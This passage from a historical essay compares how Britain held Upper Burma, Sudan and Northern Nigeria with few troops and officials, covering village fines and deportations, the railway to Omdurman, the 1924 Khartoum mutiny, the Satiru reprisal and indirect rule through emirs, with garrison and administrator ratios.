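By the middle of 1886, White had concluded that he needed to occupy the disturbed districts closely. The bands could kill anyone who had helped a column once it moved on, but a permanent post could protect at least the people nearby. The National Army Museum in London credits Sir Frederick Roberts, the Commander-in-Chief in India, with encouraging a network of small posts backed by mobile columns. During 1887 the number of posts rose from 192 to 259, as the police added 125 and the army gave up 58.

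Crosthwaite worked hard to stop his officers from setting up still more posts, because each new one took men from the reserve meant to rescue it. He set the minimum garrison at 25 men, later raising it to 40, and the minimum patrol at ten. In 1888 an officer ignored these orders and put ten men in a shed at the edge of a forest. Attackers shot seven of them in two volleys.

The most useful troops were mounted. The leaders of the bands rode ponies and were usually the first to escape, so White asked for three more cavalry regiments. He thought the horses and lances frightened the Burmese, who knew only ponies. Mounted infantry killed Bo Swe in October 1887. Steamers still moved troops along the main river, but the bands could see them coming. At Yenangyaung, where a launch patrolled regularly, raiders apparently waited for it to pass before crossing.

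The Spectator (1912), in a review of Crosthwaite's book, called the military police the chief agency in the pacification. The government first planned to recruit 9,000 of them in India and 7,000 in Burma. It soon gave up on the Burmese, whom British officers considered undisciplined. The force was Indian except for a few companies of Karens, a people of Burma whom the British thought more loyal. The Indian police were cheaper than British soldiers, but they were foreigners to the people they policed and could not find out who was feeding the bands. Crosthwaite therefore wanted Burmese civil police in every police post to gather information.

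Crosthwaite also disarmed the population. In 1888 and 1889 the government collected many thousands of firearms, most of them antiques. This was another way to create a difference in firepower, by taking weapons from one side instead of improving the other's. The difference was already large. During 1888 the military police in Upper Burma had 46 men killed and counted 312 dead among the bands. Yet Crosthwaite attributes the bands' final collapse mainly to pressure on the villages.

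### The Village Regulation

Crosthwaite had governed Lower Burma for a year in 1883 and 1884. The British had put groups of villages there under tax collectors, who had no other powers and could not know everyone in their area. Gangs got food and warnings from people who appeared to live ordinary lives, and the courts could rarely convict them.

Upper Burma still had a headman in every village. The post was hereditary by custom, and under the king the headman and a committee had divided the village's tax among the households. Crosthwaite's Village Regulation, which became law in October 1887, gave headmen legal powers and made them answerable to the British. It also made villagers jointly responsible for certain crimes. They had to resist gangs, and if the tracks of stolen cattle led to their village, they had to follow the trail onward or pay for the animals. If someone helped a gang, a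 district officer could order that person to live elsewhere.

He reasoned that a foreign government could not deal with every person separately, especially in a country without landlords or a hereditary nobility outside the royal family. It needed someone in each village who knew the others and had influence over them. The system would work only if respectable men were willing to be headmen, and in 1887 that could get them killed. In a few weeks that autumn, the bands in one part of the country murdered a headman, another headman's wife and a government interpreter. One township officer spent his nights in a small fort or on the far side of a creek.

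### Fines and deportations

Robber bands had controlled Sagaing, near Mandalay, for years before the British came. About twenty leaders, with a thousand armed men between them, each taxed his own area. The army covered the district with posts but hardly ever saw a dacoit, because the bands had no reason to attack villages that paid them. Crosthwaite concluded that he had to make the villagers "fear us more than the dacoits".

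In 1888 his officers told villages to bring in their men from the bands by a fixed date, or the government would deport the men's relatives and sympathisers. The villagers did not believe the threat until the deportations began. The government also fined villages that sheltered the bands. Soldiers and police kept hunting the bands, and by the end of the year they had killed 26 leaders and captured another 26. One of the captives, Min O, said the fines had ruined him. The villagers could not pay both him and the government, and only the government could still enforce payment, so they turned him away.

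In May 1889 the government began removing relatives and fining villages every two weeks in Minbu, the district where Phayre had died. That July a Burmese township officer, acting on a tip, led police to Ottama, who had only one follower with him. In Myingyan a former royal cavalry officer named Ya Nyun had survived three years of pursuit. The government adopted the same measures there in mid-April 1890, and he surrendered on 30 May.

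In three districts, the bands collapsed within weeks or months of these measures. The measures began at different times, so it is unlikely that the bands were simply exhausted everywhere at once. But the army had already worn the bands down, the government had offered pardons to ordinary members, and Minbu had new and more energetic officers, so the measures were not the only cause. The government also needed the soldiers and police to collect the fines and carry out the deportations.

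In Magwe the government moved whole villages away from the forested hills, and Crosthwaite admits it moved some too far from their fields. Some people said the moves had led men to join the dacoit bands. The villagers told him they preferred dacoits to the hardship, but he refused to let them go home that season because they admitted they would have to feed the bands again. Lost Footsteps puts deaths from the fighting in the thousands and deaths from the related famine in the tens of thousands.

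### Did abolishing the monarchy cause the war?

Many resistance leaders claimed to be princes or to act for one. Ottama said he had a prince's commission, and another leader called himself the viceroy of a prince living in French India. This suggests that the monarchy still had a following that the British could have used. The Shan States are better evidence, because the British kept the local chiefs there, sent small expeditions in the winter of 1887 to 1888 and met little serious opposition. All the chiefs had submitted by March 1890. But years of fighting among themselves had brought parts of their country close to famine, so they had more reason than most rulers to accept a peace imposed from outside.

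There is also good evidence that some kind of war would have come anyway. The army at Ava refused to surrender even though the king's own government ordered it to. Armed bands had spread under Thibaw, some of them in league with his ministers, and a puppet king would have inherited them. Lost Footsteps reverses the cause and effect, saying that the fighting turned the British against their original plan for ruling the country. The fighting may have reinforced that decision, but the British annexed the country about a month after Mandalay fell, before most of the resistance took place.

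The National Army Museum says the great majority of the insurgents were anti-colonial, while Crosthwaite thought the bands soon became ordinary brigands. As a British official, he had an obvious reason to prefer that description. His own evidence is mixed, since Ya Nyun's men tortured and murdered villagers, while Ottama ran something close to a government, with five lieutenants in charge of separate areas. If the museum is right, a king under British control might not have satisfied many of the insurgents.

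Disorder would probably have followed the invasion in any case, but abolishing the court with nothing ready to replace it likely made the disorder worse and longer. Crosthwaite himself thought that a slower occupation, with more troops and a full civil staff, might have spared the people some years of anarchy. That would have made the conquest more expensive, and the steamers had allowed the British to take Mandalay without the extra troops or the civil staff.

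## Sudan, 1896 to 1924: machine guns, gunboats and a desert railway

The British took two and a half years to reach Omdurman, the enemy's capital in Sudan, and then destroyed the army defending it in one morning. In Upper Burma, they had reached the capital in two weeks but then fought guerrillas for more than four years.

Egypt had ruled Sudan for about sixty years when, in 1881, a religious teacher named Muhammad Ahmad declared himself the Mahdi, the divinely guided leader whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. His followers captured Khartoum in 1885. He died a few months later, and his successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, ruled from Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. Britain had meanwhile occupied Egypt and put British officers in charge of the Egyptian Army. In March 1896 it sent that army south under its British commander, or Sirdar, Herbert Kitchener.

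### Supplying an army across the desert

Winston Churchill wrote in *The River War* that "the Khalifa was conquered on the railway". He had served as a cavalry officer in the last weeks of the campaign and admired the engineers, but the details he gives support this claim.

Boats on the Nile were the cheapest way to carry supplies, but rapids (cataracts) blocked the river in several places. In 1896 Kitchener used a railway to get around them as he advanced on the province of Dongola. In August storms washed away 12 to 14 miles of track. He put 5,000 men on the repairs, and trains were running again within seven days. Often only three of the eight old locomotives worked, and the engineers had to stop building three times so that the trains could carry food to the army. Cholera killed 919 soldiers and camp followers that summer, including 19 British soldiers.

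Beyond Dongola the Nile makes a long bend full of cataracts, with banks too rough for a railway. Kitchener could have crossed the desert to Berber or Metemma, but the Khalifa would probably have defended both towns, and the wells along the route would have helped raiders cut the railway line. Kitchener needed a large army to take either town and a railway to feed that army, but he could not safely build the railway until he held the town.

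He got around this by building the railway from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed, across about 230 miles of desert with so little water that raiders could hardly reach the track. Abu Hamed was weakly defended, and in August 1897 some 3,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers marched up the river and took it before the railway arrived.

The lack of water was hard on the builders too. Each locomotive had to carry enough water to reach the end of the track and return, which would take up a third of a train's carrying capacity as the line neared completion. The chief engineer, Édouard Girouard, obtained a hundred 1,500-gallon tanks, and the army ordered 15 new engines and 200 trucks. Each train brought material for 2,500 yards of track, so the line needed about 160 loads, as well as daily food and water for some 2,500 people. The labourers included Egyptians, southern Sudanese and released Mahdist prisoners.

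The railway reached Abu Hamed in October 1897 and the Atbara river, a tributary of the Nile, the following July. A journey of about 18 days by boat and camel now took about 24 hours if the engines did not fail. The 1896 army of 15,000 had included only one British infantry battalion. In 1898 Kitchener could bring and feed 8,200 British soldiers, so the railway increased the number of metropolitan troops during the conquest.

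The desert railway also carried warships. In 1896 it had taken 2,000 men an hour and a half to haul each of the older steamers through about a hundred yards of the Second Cataract. The new gunboats came from England in pieces. The first, the *Zafir*, was 140 feet long but needed little more than three feet of water, and it carried three quick-firing guns and four Maxims. Workers in London built it in eight weeks and took it apart, and the army reassembled it beside the Nile. A cylinder burst on its first trip. In 1898 the railway delivered three more gunboats, also in sections.

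### Omdurman, 2 September 1898

Kitchener reached Omdurman with about 25,800 men, of whom 17,600, or 68 per cent, were Egyptian and Sudanese. On land they had 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims, and the gunboats had another 36 artillery pieces and 24 Maxims. Churchill puts the Khalifa's army at 52,000, while other estimates go as low as 35,000. At least 12,000 of the Khalifa's men had rifles, but many of the others had only spears or swords.

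The day before the battle, the gunboats silenced forts that mounted nearly fifty guns. Kitchener then drew up his army in a thin curve with its back to the river. His officers feared an attack in the dark, when their men could not open fire until the enemy was within 400 yards. The Khalifa waited for daylight and sent about 15,000 men across an open plain.

Kitchener's artillery opened fire at about 3,000 yards. About twenty shells hit one division in the first minute after it came over a ridge. By most accounts, some British infantry fired their first volleys at 2,000 yards or more. Churchill described the plain afterwards in an extract published by the International Churchill Society (2014). Shells had killed men in groups of five or six. Rifle fire had begun to take effect about 1,000 yards from the British line, where there was a body every ten yards. The combined fire of artillery, Maxims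 and rifles had been heaviest from about 800 yards.

Most estimates of the Mahdist dead are between 10,000 and 12,000, with perhaps 13,000 wounded. Kitchener's army had about 48 killed and 382 wounded, so more than 200 Mahdists died for each of his soldiers killed.

The journalist Edwin Arnold credited the victory to Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the gun. Nobody counted deaths by weapon, but artillery and rifles probably caused most of them. The attackers had advanced a mile or more under artillery fire before they reached the area where the Maxims did most of their damage. At a generous guess of 40 riflemen per Maxim, the 44 guns equalled 1,760 men, and the army had about ten times that many infantry. Several Maxims also ran out of cooling water, and their crews had to refill them from soldiers' water bottles.

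African infantry did some of the hardest fighting. After the first attack failed, Kitchener began marching towards the city, and two large Mahdist forces attacked Colonel Hector MacDonald's brigade. The brigade had about 3,000 men, mostly with older single-shot rifles, in one Egyptian and three Sudanese battalions. These included the 11th Sudanese, the battalion from which the mutineers of 1924 would come. The two forces attacked one after the other, so MacDonald's men had time to turn and face the second. Churchill thought Kitchener would have won even if they had attacked together, though with heavier losses.

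The result also depended on the Khalifa's decision to attack. In April 1898, a smaller Mahdist army stayed behind trenches and a thorn fence near the Atbara, and Kitchener's troops had to storm the position. About 80 of them were killed, more than at Omdurman, where they faced perhaps three times as many enemies. Machine guns had a mixed record in other battles too. At the Shangani river in 1893, Maxims helped a column of about 700 men, sheltering behind wagons, beat off several thousand Ndebele. At Abu Klea in Sudan in 1885, an earlier type of machine gun jammed and the Mahdists broke into the British square.

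The Khalifa escaped from Omdurman. In November 1899 a force of 8,000 caught up with him and killed him, losing three men.

### Troops, officials and the Mahdi's son

In 1899 Britain and Egypt agreed to rule Sudan jointly, in an arrangement called the Condominium. In practice, the governor-general was British and also commanded the Egyptian Army, which supplied most of the garrison. Reginald Wingate, who governed from 1899 to 1916, described the garrison during the first two years of the First World War in a report printed by The London Gazette (1919). Britain supplied one infantry battalion and 65 artillerymen. British and Egyptian Army regulars together numbered just over 14,000, including some reinforcements for a campaign in Darfur in the west. There were also about 660 local part-regular soldiers and 3,925 armed police.

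Nobody knew the population of Sudan. Wingate wrote that there were at most 6,500 Christians outside the garrison, less than a fifth of one per cent of the people. If there were 6,500, the population was more than 3.25 million. *Transnationalism from Below after the First World War*, a study of the 1924 protests, gives six million for that year. The table uses both figures and assumes that the British battalion was close to full strength.

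| Garrison, 1914 to 1916 | Number | Per thousand people, if 3.25 million | Per thousand people, if 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| British battalion and artillerymen | about 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| All regular troops | about 14,000 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Regulars, part-regulars and armed police | about 18,600 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Relative to its population, Sudan had roughly three to five times as many regular soldiers as India had in 1889, despite the overwhelming victory at Omdurman. Its ratio of British soldiers to population was about the same as India's or lower. Distance explains some of the difference, since the garrison had 46 posts spread over about a million square miles, with one soldier or armed policeman for every 54 square miles.

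About 110 British officers and civilians ran the provinces. There was one for every 30,000 to 55,000 people, depending on the population estimate, so most Sudanese would rarely have met any of them. The civilians belonged to what was later called the Sudan Political Service, which recruited mainly from British universities and had a reputation for choosing athletes. About 400 men served in it in all. In 1924 the government also had about 1,800 Egyptian and 1,500 Sudanese clerks.

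The First World War tested this small administration. Wingate's government bought some 14,000 camels for the British forces, and he admitted that it could not have done so without the help of local notables and sheikhs. When Ali Dinar, the Sultan of Darfur, renounced his allegiance, the government could not spare troops, so it negotiated to gain time before conquering Darfur in 1916.

The war also made the government more dependent on religious leaders, because the Ottoman sultan, whom many Muslims regarded as their caliph, was now Britain's enemy. Sayyid Ali al-Mirghani, the head of a religious order that had opposed the Mahdi, was already an ally. The government also turned to Sayyid Abd al-Rahman al-Mahdi, the Mahdi's son, whom it had kept under close watch. It let him visit his father's followers to encourage loyalty to the government, and the visits also helped him rebuild the movement.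 *The Governor-Generalship of Sir Lee Stack in the Sudan* (Daly, 1977) describes how officials tried both to use his influence and to limit it. By 1925 he was arguably the most powerful man in Sudan outside the government, and Britain knighted him in 1926.

This did not end the danger of religious revolt. In 1921 followers of a local holy man attacked the government post at Nyala, in Darfur, and killed a British official. But Daly finds that by 1924 the government saw a greater threat in Sudanese nationalism, which it blamed on Egyptian officers and officials.

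### The mutiny of November 1924

Egypt became formally independent in 1922, but Britain reserved the question of Sudan for later negotiations. Most of the garrison now belonged to the Egyptian army, and Egypt's leaders wanted Britain out of Sudan. The army's Sudanese soldiers swore an oath to the Egyptian ruler as well as to the British Sirdar. In the summer of 1924 the White Flag League, led by a former Sudanese officer named Ali Abd al-Latif, organised demonstrations for union with Egypt. Cadets of the Khartoum Military School marched in protest after his arrest. An Egyptian railway battalion rioted at Atbara, an important railway town. The Spectator (1924) reported that Sudanese mounted troops, apparently without orders, fired on the rioters and killed four.

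British officials had been planning to remove the Egyptian troops since 1920, according to the Melik Society's short history *The Sudan Defence Force*. In May 1924 Colonel Hubert Huddleston, a senior officer in Khartoum, wrote a memorandum on removing the Egyptians from the army in Sudan, partly for political security and partly to save money. Sir Lee Stack, the governor-general and Sirdar, said that autumn that "our difficulty is to find excuse for drastic action". Egyptian nationalists shot him in Cairo on 19 November, and he died the next day.

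Lord Allenby, the British high commissioner in Egypt, gave the Egyptian government an ultimatum on 22 November. Among other things, he demanded that it withdraw all Egyptian officers and all purely Egyptian units from Sudan. The Sudanese units would become a separate force under British command. Egypt rejected these terms, and on 23 November the British in Khartoum received orders to begin the evacuation. The mutiny broke out during the evacuation, after the British had already decided to expel the Egyptian units.

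Many Sudanese officers feared for their careers, because Huddleston had called their pay excessive and Stack had proposed disbanding their battalions. They also worried about their oath of loyalty to King Fuad of Egypt. In September one officer told a British official that his British superiors had made him swear it, and that as a religious man he felt bound by it. Huddleston wrote that month that officers who opposed the British could not be called disloyal, because they were Fuad's men, "his officers and not ours".

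At Khartoum North, across the Blue Nile from the capital, an Egyptian battalion and the Egyptian artillery refused to leave without an order from the king. On 27 November a group from the 11th Sudanese set out to join them. *Transnationalism from Below after the First World War* puts the group at six officers and about 200 men. They took machine guns and ammunition from the Musketry School and marched towards the bridge. They attacked nobody on the way, and the British families they passed thought it was an exercise.

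Troops of the Argyll and Sutherland Highlanders, a Scottish regiment, blocked the road. Huddleston, now acting Sirdar, walked towards the mutineers and gave his name. One of them answered, "We do not know Huddleston Pasha, we know only Rifat Pasha", meaning the senior Egyptian artillery officer. When they again refused his orders, Huddleston told the Highlanders to open fire with Vickers guns, a later version of the Maxim.

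The mutineers ran into the grounds of the military hospital, where they killed one British and two Syrian doctors and three Egyptians. Some escaped during the night. The rest held out in a building the next day against machine guns and bombs, and drove off an infantry assault. The British brought up a howitzer and shelled the building at point-blank range for several hours. Huddleston reported that nobody inside survived, although a newspaper report on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, says the survivors surrendered. Its headline says ten British soldiers were killed, while the University of Central Arkansas' *Anglo-Egyptian Sudan (1922-1956)* puts the total dead at about 30. A court sentenced four officers to death. Three were executed on 5 December, and Huddleston reduced the fourth's sentence to 15 years in prison.

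The Spectator (1924) reported that Huddleston had given the mutineers every chance to surrender, but Daly thinks Huddleston might have avoided bloodshed. The Egyptian units at Khartoum North obeyed once they had an order from the Egyptian war minister, but nobody obtained one for the Sudanese. At Talodi, in the south-west, the 10th Sudanese also resisted the evacuation. The arrival of British troops and an order from the war minister ended that dispute without casualties. At one barracks in the capital, British officials went in and explained the situation to the soldiers, who stayed calm.

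Papers Past's *The Khartoum Mutiny*, a contemporary comment, noted with surprise that British officers would have felt certain of these men's loyalty. The Sudanese battalions had helped to defeat the Khalifa and had guarded the country ever since. They were now more dangerous to the British in Khartoum than the Mahdi's followers, whose leader was cooperating with the government. As in India in 1857, the British had a much smaller advantage in firepower over soldiers they had trained. A howitzer was enough against a few hundred men in one building, but it might not have been if the other Sudanese battalions had joined them and the Egyptian artillery had fired on the British barracks. An official inquiry claimed that Egyptian officers had promised this support, but Daly finds little solid evidence of it.

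More than 2,600 Egyptian soldiers had left by 4 December. In January 1925 the government formed the Sudan Defence Force, in which Sudanese soldiers served under British and, increasingly, Sudanese officers. Egypt had no control over the force, although Britain let Egypt keep its flag in Sudan and expected it to make an annual payment. On the eve of the Second World War the force had about 4,500 men, or roughly 0.75 per thousand people if the population was still six million. That figure excludes the police and the British battalions, but it is still far below the 14,000 regulars of 1916. Motor vehicles and aircraft made a smaller force more practical, but the cut began with the removal of troops the government no longer trusted.

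The government also became more suspicious of the educated Sudanese it had trained as clerks and officers. Under Stack it had recruited them while working with traditional leaders. After his death it turned to indirect rule through tribal chiefs, although Daly points out that the tribal structure was already breaking down.

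## Northern Nigeria, 1900 to 1914: a small force ruling through emirs

Britain took over Northern Nigeria from the Royal Niger Company, a chartered trading company, at the start of 1900. Most of the territory belonged, at least in name, to the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim empire that grew out of a religious war a century earlier. An emir governed each province and owed allegiance to the Sultan of Sokoto. Frederick Lugard, the first British High Commissioner, defeated the caliphate in 1903. He kept the emirates, with their courts and tax collectors, and put British officials over them, whereas in Upper Burma the British had abolished the royal court within months of taking the capital.

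Much of the evidence comes from Lugard. Johnston (1967), in *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto*, warns that Lugard was not a disinterested witness to the war of 1903, because he had to persuade a sceptical government beforehand that it was necessary and show afterwards that it had been justified.

### The Frontier Force and the conquest of 1903

Lugard had raised the West African Frontier Force from 1898, when Britain and France were competing for the region. Its soldiers were African and its officers and some of its sergeants were British. The men commended for bravery in 1903 included Gado Zaria, Bako Ninge and Lonyeh Yagba, according to The London Gazette (1903). Zaria, Ningi and Yagba are places in Northern Nigeria, so the force was probably recruiting at least some of its men from the country it was conquering.

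Unlike India, Northern Nigeria had no British battalions to watch these troops, and Africans operated the artillery. The London Gazette describes a column of 1906 in which 33 African gunners operated two light guns under one British officer and one British sergeant or corporal. The British therefore had almost no advantage in firepower over their own soldiers, though they had a large one over the emirs.

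Lugard's officers had already tried his method in Bauchi, an eastern emirate, in February 1902. Some 615 African soldiers with two guns and four Maxims marched on the capital, and the faction that favoured war gave up when it saw the size of the force. According to Lugard (1903), in *Northern Nigeria. Report for 1902*, his deputy William Wallace called the headmen together, told them he was deposing the emir for misrule, and invited them to choose a successor. They named the heir at once. The column left one company as a garrison and moved on.

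Kano was a harder target. Its walls were up to 40 feet thick at the base, and when Colonel Thomas Morland attacked on 3 February 1903, his guns had no effect on them. He moved half a mile to another gate, blew it in and sent a storming party through. The London Gazette puts the defenders' dead at about 300, while Morland had 14 men wounded and none killed. Morland's force numbered 839 of all ranks, according to Hansard (1903), and History Today's *The Fall of Kano* reports that it had four artillery pieces and four machine guns.

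The emir had been away at Sokoto with much of his cavalry. Part of his army met Lieutenant Wright and about 45 mounted infantry on the way home. Wright's men formed a square around their horses in thick thorn bush, and the horsemen charged for two hours. The men in the square held their fire until the enemy was within 50 yards, and afterwards found 65 horsemen dead nearby, including 11 leading chiefs of Kano. The London Gazette (1903) reports one man wounded on Wright's side. Wright had no Maxim and won the fight with disciplined rifle fire.

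Sokoto fell on 15 March after what Lugard called "feeble resistance". Sultan Attahiru fled, but his vizier and his brother came back within four days with many followers. The column could advance with so few men partly because some 550 infantry, including troops from Lagos, were available to hold Kano and Zaria behind it, and another 297 soldiers had come from Southern Nigeria as a reserve.

Attahiru went east, and tens of thousands of people joined him. British troops killed him at Burmi on 27 July. Wallace wrote in The London Gazette that the fighting there was the most severe the force had yet faced in Northern Nigeria. The capitals had fallen quickly, but many ordinary people left home rather than live under Christian rule.

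### What an emir did in a year

In March 1903 Lugard told the notables at Sokoto that the right to appoint rulers and levy taxes had passed to Britain by conquest. He then installed a new Sultan, Muhammad Attahiru II, and promised not to interfere with Islam. A British official called a Resident would live near each important emir and advise him.

The emir's government did the routine work. Village heads collected tax from households and passed it to district heads, who passed it to the emir. The British took a share, a quarter at first and later half. Muslim judges heard cases about debt, land, marriage, inheritance and theft. The emir's police made arrests and ran the prison.

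Lugard had fewer than a hundred administrators, called political officers, for a population usually put at about 9 million. At five people per household, each officer would have had some 18,000 households to assess for tax. At 50 a day, this would have taken him almost a year, with no days off and no time to hear court cases. He would also have needed to know who owned which fields and herds, which the village heads already knew.

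Emirs also dealt with dissent before it reached the British. In 1902 a preacher in Bida called for the expulsion of both the British and the emir. The emir's police arrested him quietly, and a local court gave him six months in the town dungeon. *Revolutionary Mahdism and Resistance to Early Colonial Rule in Northern Nigeria* (Hogendorn and Lovejoy 1979) describes how the Sultan of Sokoto himself reported a man who claimed to be the Mahdi in January 1904. The man died in custody. The British official in Sokoto had told the Sultan to consult him before passing sentence, which limited the court's freedom to act.

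The emirs and their officials had their own reasons to cooperate. They kept their offices and much of their income, and the British would now protect them against rivals. The vizier of Sokoto, Muhammad al-Bukhari, wrote a religious defence of cooperation. He argued that if all good Muslims emigrated, the country would become a land of unbelief, so some had to stay in office to protect the rest. But these rulers lost support among their subjects by cooperating. People in Sokoto and Gwandu, the caliphate's second capital, now paid a poll tax and a cattle tax that no one had collected there before the conquest.

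### The smallest garrison so far

The Northern Nigeria Regiment, the part of the Frontier Force stationed in the territory, had roughly 2,500 to 3,000 African soldiers in about 1906, by the usual estimates. That is about 0.3 soldiers per thousand people in a population of 9 million. Including the armed constabulary, perhaps a thousand men, raises the garrison ratio to about 0.4. The regiment's 200 or so British officers and sergeants come to 0.02 per thousand, or one for every 45,000 people. The population figure is an estimate, and if the true number was 8 or 10 million, the ratios would shift by about a tenth.

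India had 0.83 soldiers per thousand people in 1889, and Sudan had at least 2.3 regulars per thousand during the First World War. Northern Nigeria had less than half of India's ratio and lacked a comparable railway network. The line from the coast did not reach Kano until 1911.

The count leaves out the emirs' own horsemen, who were not soldiers of the colonial government. In an emergency Sokoto could call out several thousand, at least as many as the whole regiment, though they might not have fought for the British.

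### Satiru, 1906

Satiru was a village of about 5,000 people, 14 miles south of Sokoto. Poor clerics had founded it in about 1894, and it took in escaped slaves and paid no tax to the Sultan, before or after the conquest. Hogendorn and Lovejoy call its beliefs revolutionary Mahdism, because its people opposed slavery and wanted to get rid of the emirs as well as the Europeans. In January 1906 Dan Makafo, a nearly blind preacher, arrived in Satiru after starting a revolt against the French in neighbouring Niger. The British did not know about that revolt. In February the villagers destroyed a nearby village that would not join them.

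On 14 February the acting Resident, Hillary, went to Satiru with a company of mounted infantry. He hoped to avoid bloodshed, so he and his assistant rode ahead, shouting that they had come to talk. Lugard (1907), in *Despatch relating to Field Operations*, says that Lieutenant Blackwood feared for their lives and galloped his men after them. The villagers charged while the soldiers were still trying to move forward in a square. Some villagers had spears and bows, but most carried hoes, axes and other farm tools. They killed Hillary, his assistant, Blackwood and 25 of the 69 African soldiers, and captured the company's Maxim. Two African privates rescued the wounded British doctor, and a British sergeant also escaped.

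The Maxim was of little use to a company caught out of formation. Major Goodwin, who commanded the later attack, heard that the villagers were not firing the captured Maxim or carbines.

Winston Churchill, who had fought at Omdurman and was now a junior minister, told the Commons of Lugard's report that a Mahdi had "completely defeated" the company (Hansard 1906). Lugard had enlarged his emergency striking force from about 500 men to more than 600 and sent it to fight the Tiv on the Benue river. The force was then more than 300 miles from his headquarters at Zungeru, which was 250 miles from Sokoto. The caliphate's heartland had few troops partly because the British were using so many against the Tiv, who had no king or emir to submit on their behalf.

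Sergeant Slack, an artilleryman whom the Sultan had never met, had stayed at the fort in Sokoto with his gun crew. At first it seemed that the whole company was dead and Slack was the only Briton left alive. Horsemen led by the sons of the Sultan and the vizier gathered at once to defend the fort. Others rode 90 miles to Jega for help, and villages along the road gave them fresh horses. A rider then took the news on to the end of the telegraph line, and it reached Lugard within 36 hours of the defeat. Infantry left Jega at three in the morning, and 150 local horsemen joined them on the way. Chiefs arrived with their followers and scouted day and night for five miles around the fort.

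Goodwin's relief column of about 150 men reached Sokoto on 1 March, more than two weeks after the defeat. It had marched 214 miles in eight and a half days, and the Sultan had ordered towns along the route to have food ready. Mounted infantry from Kano followed on 4 March and more infantry on 8 March. Hogendorn and Lovejoy think the British could not have concentrated these troops without the emirs, who sent pledges of support from almost every emirate and helped keep order while the soldiers were away.

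The villagers never attacked the fort, so Sokoto's horsemen never had to defend it in battle. They helped the garrison most by not joining the revolt. If the Sultan had changed sides, the few men in the fort would have faced thousands of cavalry instead of receiving their help, and the relief column would have had to fight for its food.

Sokoto's help also had limits. On 17 February its leaders marched on Satiru with 8,000 men by Lugard's count, or 3,000 by Hogendorn and Lovejoy's, but the men refused to attack. Lugard thought they were afraid of a village that had beaten British-led troops, but a cleric in Sokoto wrote that the British had conquered the people and taxed them, "and now they want us to fight their wars for them". The Emir of Gwandu secretly encouraged the rebels, and the British removed him soon afterwards.

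The revolt at Satiru threatened the Sultan at least as much as the British, so he was defending his own position when he sided with them. A revolt that promised to restore the emirs' independence would have been a much harder test of their loyalty.

### The reprisal

Goodwin attacked on 10 March with 517 African soldiers, 30 Britons, two Maxims and a light gun. He wanted the villagers to charge his infantry in the open, as they had charged Blackwood, so his scouts drew back without firing. When the first group of villagers was about 150 yards away, he opened fire with the Maxims and rifles. His infantry then cleared the village with bayonets and burned it, while the mounted infantry and Sokoto's horsemen hunted down people who fled.

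Hogendorn and Lovejoy put the dead at about 2,000 and say that Sokoto's men took another 3,000 women and children into servitude. A 1906 report in the Evening Star gives 300 dead, but it went out within two days of the battle and may cover only part of the killing. The higher figure is also doubtful, because the dead and the captives add up exactly to the village's estimated population. One of the numbers may have been calculated by subtracting the other from that total. Goodwin thought he had faced no more than 1,500 fighters, so if 2,000 people died, many of them were not fighters.

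An Islamic court tried Dan Makafo, and the public executioner beheaded him on 22 March. The people of Sokoto levelled what remained of Satiru, and the Sultan cursed anyone who built or farmed there. HumAngle's *Still, There Is Nothing Where Satiru Was* (2026) reports that the site is still empty and unmarked. *Northern Nigeria, 1906-7* records that the British later made the Sultan an honorary member of an order of chivalry. Lugard had counted the slave trade among the evils his government would end, but his most important ally had now taken thousands of captives with British help.

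Lugard then turned on Hadejia, an emirate east of Kano whose leaders had defied him for three years. He wrote in The London Gazette that he had to restore the prestige "on which our rule depends". Hadejia had forced him to keep 250 soldiers, roughly a tenth of the regiment, near Kano, and he could not use them elsewhere even in an emergency. The regiment would have been too small if a dozen emirates had behaved this way. In April nearly 700 soldiers entered the town of Hadejia, and their fire cut down most of the horsemen who charged them.

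### The thin white line

Britain governed its African colonies with few administrators, and Northern Nigeria was an extreme case. Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer in Nigeria, called these administrators the "thin white line" in 1980. He thought their power rested on coercion, collaborators, confidence and competence, and that the last two mattered most, but Richens thinks the collaborators did.

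Richens compared colonies by dividing each one's African population by its number of provincial and district administrators, which he took from official staff lists from about 1937. He left out doctors, engineers and other specialists, who mostly worked in the towns. The 33 colonies averaged about 28,000 Africans per administrator, with 5,843 in French Congo and 203,076 in Niger. Nigeria, with 56,428, was among the most thinly administered.

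The nationality of the ruling power explains only part of this range. British colonies averaged about 37,000 Africans per administrator and French colonies about 25,000, but the colonies with the highest and lowest ratios were both French. Belgium had one administrator for every 15,000 people in the Congo and one for every 67,000 in Rwanda. Richens concludes that local conditions mattered more in these colonies than Belgian policy. Rwanda was a densely populated kingdom with a working hierarchy of chiefs, which would have made it easier to govern with few officials. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because Niger, which was mostly desert, had the fewest administrators per person of all.

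Richens, who was mainly interested in what happened after independence, finds that the economies of colonies with more administrators per head later grew faster, especially where African political systems had been decentralised. He argues that thin administration left Africans competing for land and office through chiefs whose powers were open to dispute. If he is right, ruling cheaply through local intermediaries did economic harm that colonial budgets did not record.

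His figures have several weaknesses. Some of the officials on the lists were on leave or working in the capital, and an average for Nigeria hides differences between north and south. Counting names by hand is also unreliable. For Nigeria in 1920, Kirk-Greene found 331 administrators and Richens found 265. The definition of an administrator matters even more. Historians had long given 35,000 Africans per administrator for the Belgian Congo, a figure that left out 412 junior European officials who did much of the same work. Since the study counts administrators rather than soldiers, it can show how much governing the British left to others, but it can't show how much force they needed.

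Court records support the link between few officials and reliance on chiefs. In 1955 customary courts heard more than 90 per cent of cases in Nigeria, compared with less than 40 per cent in the Gambia and Southern Rhodesia. In the British colonies for which Richens has figures on both courts and administrators, customary courts generally heard a larger share of cases where administrators were scarcer.

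Local taxes are evidence that African authorities did more than carry out British orders. In the late 1940s Lord Hailey, a retired British official who had served in India, surveyed the African local governments that the British recognised in ten colonies. By then many had their own treasuries and paid for courts, schools and clinics. Treasuries in Nigeria served anywhere from just over 3,000 people to almost 3 million. By the end of the colonial period, local governments accounted for more than a fifth of all government spending in Nigeria, against 5 to 10 per cent in most British colonies in Africa.

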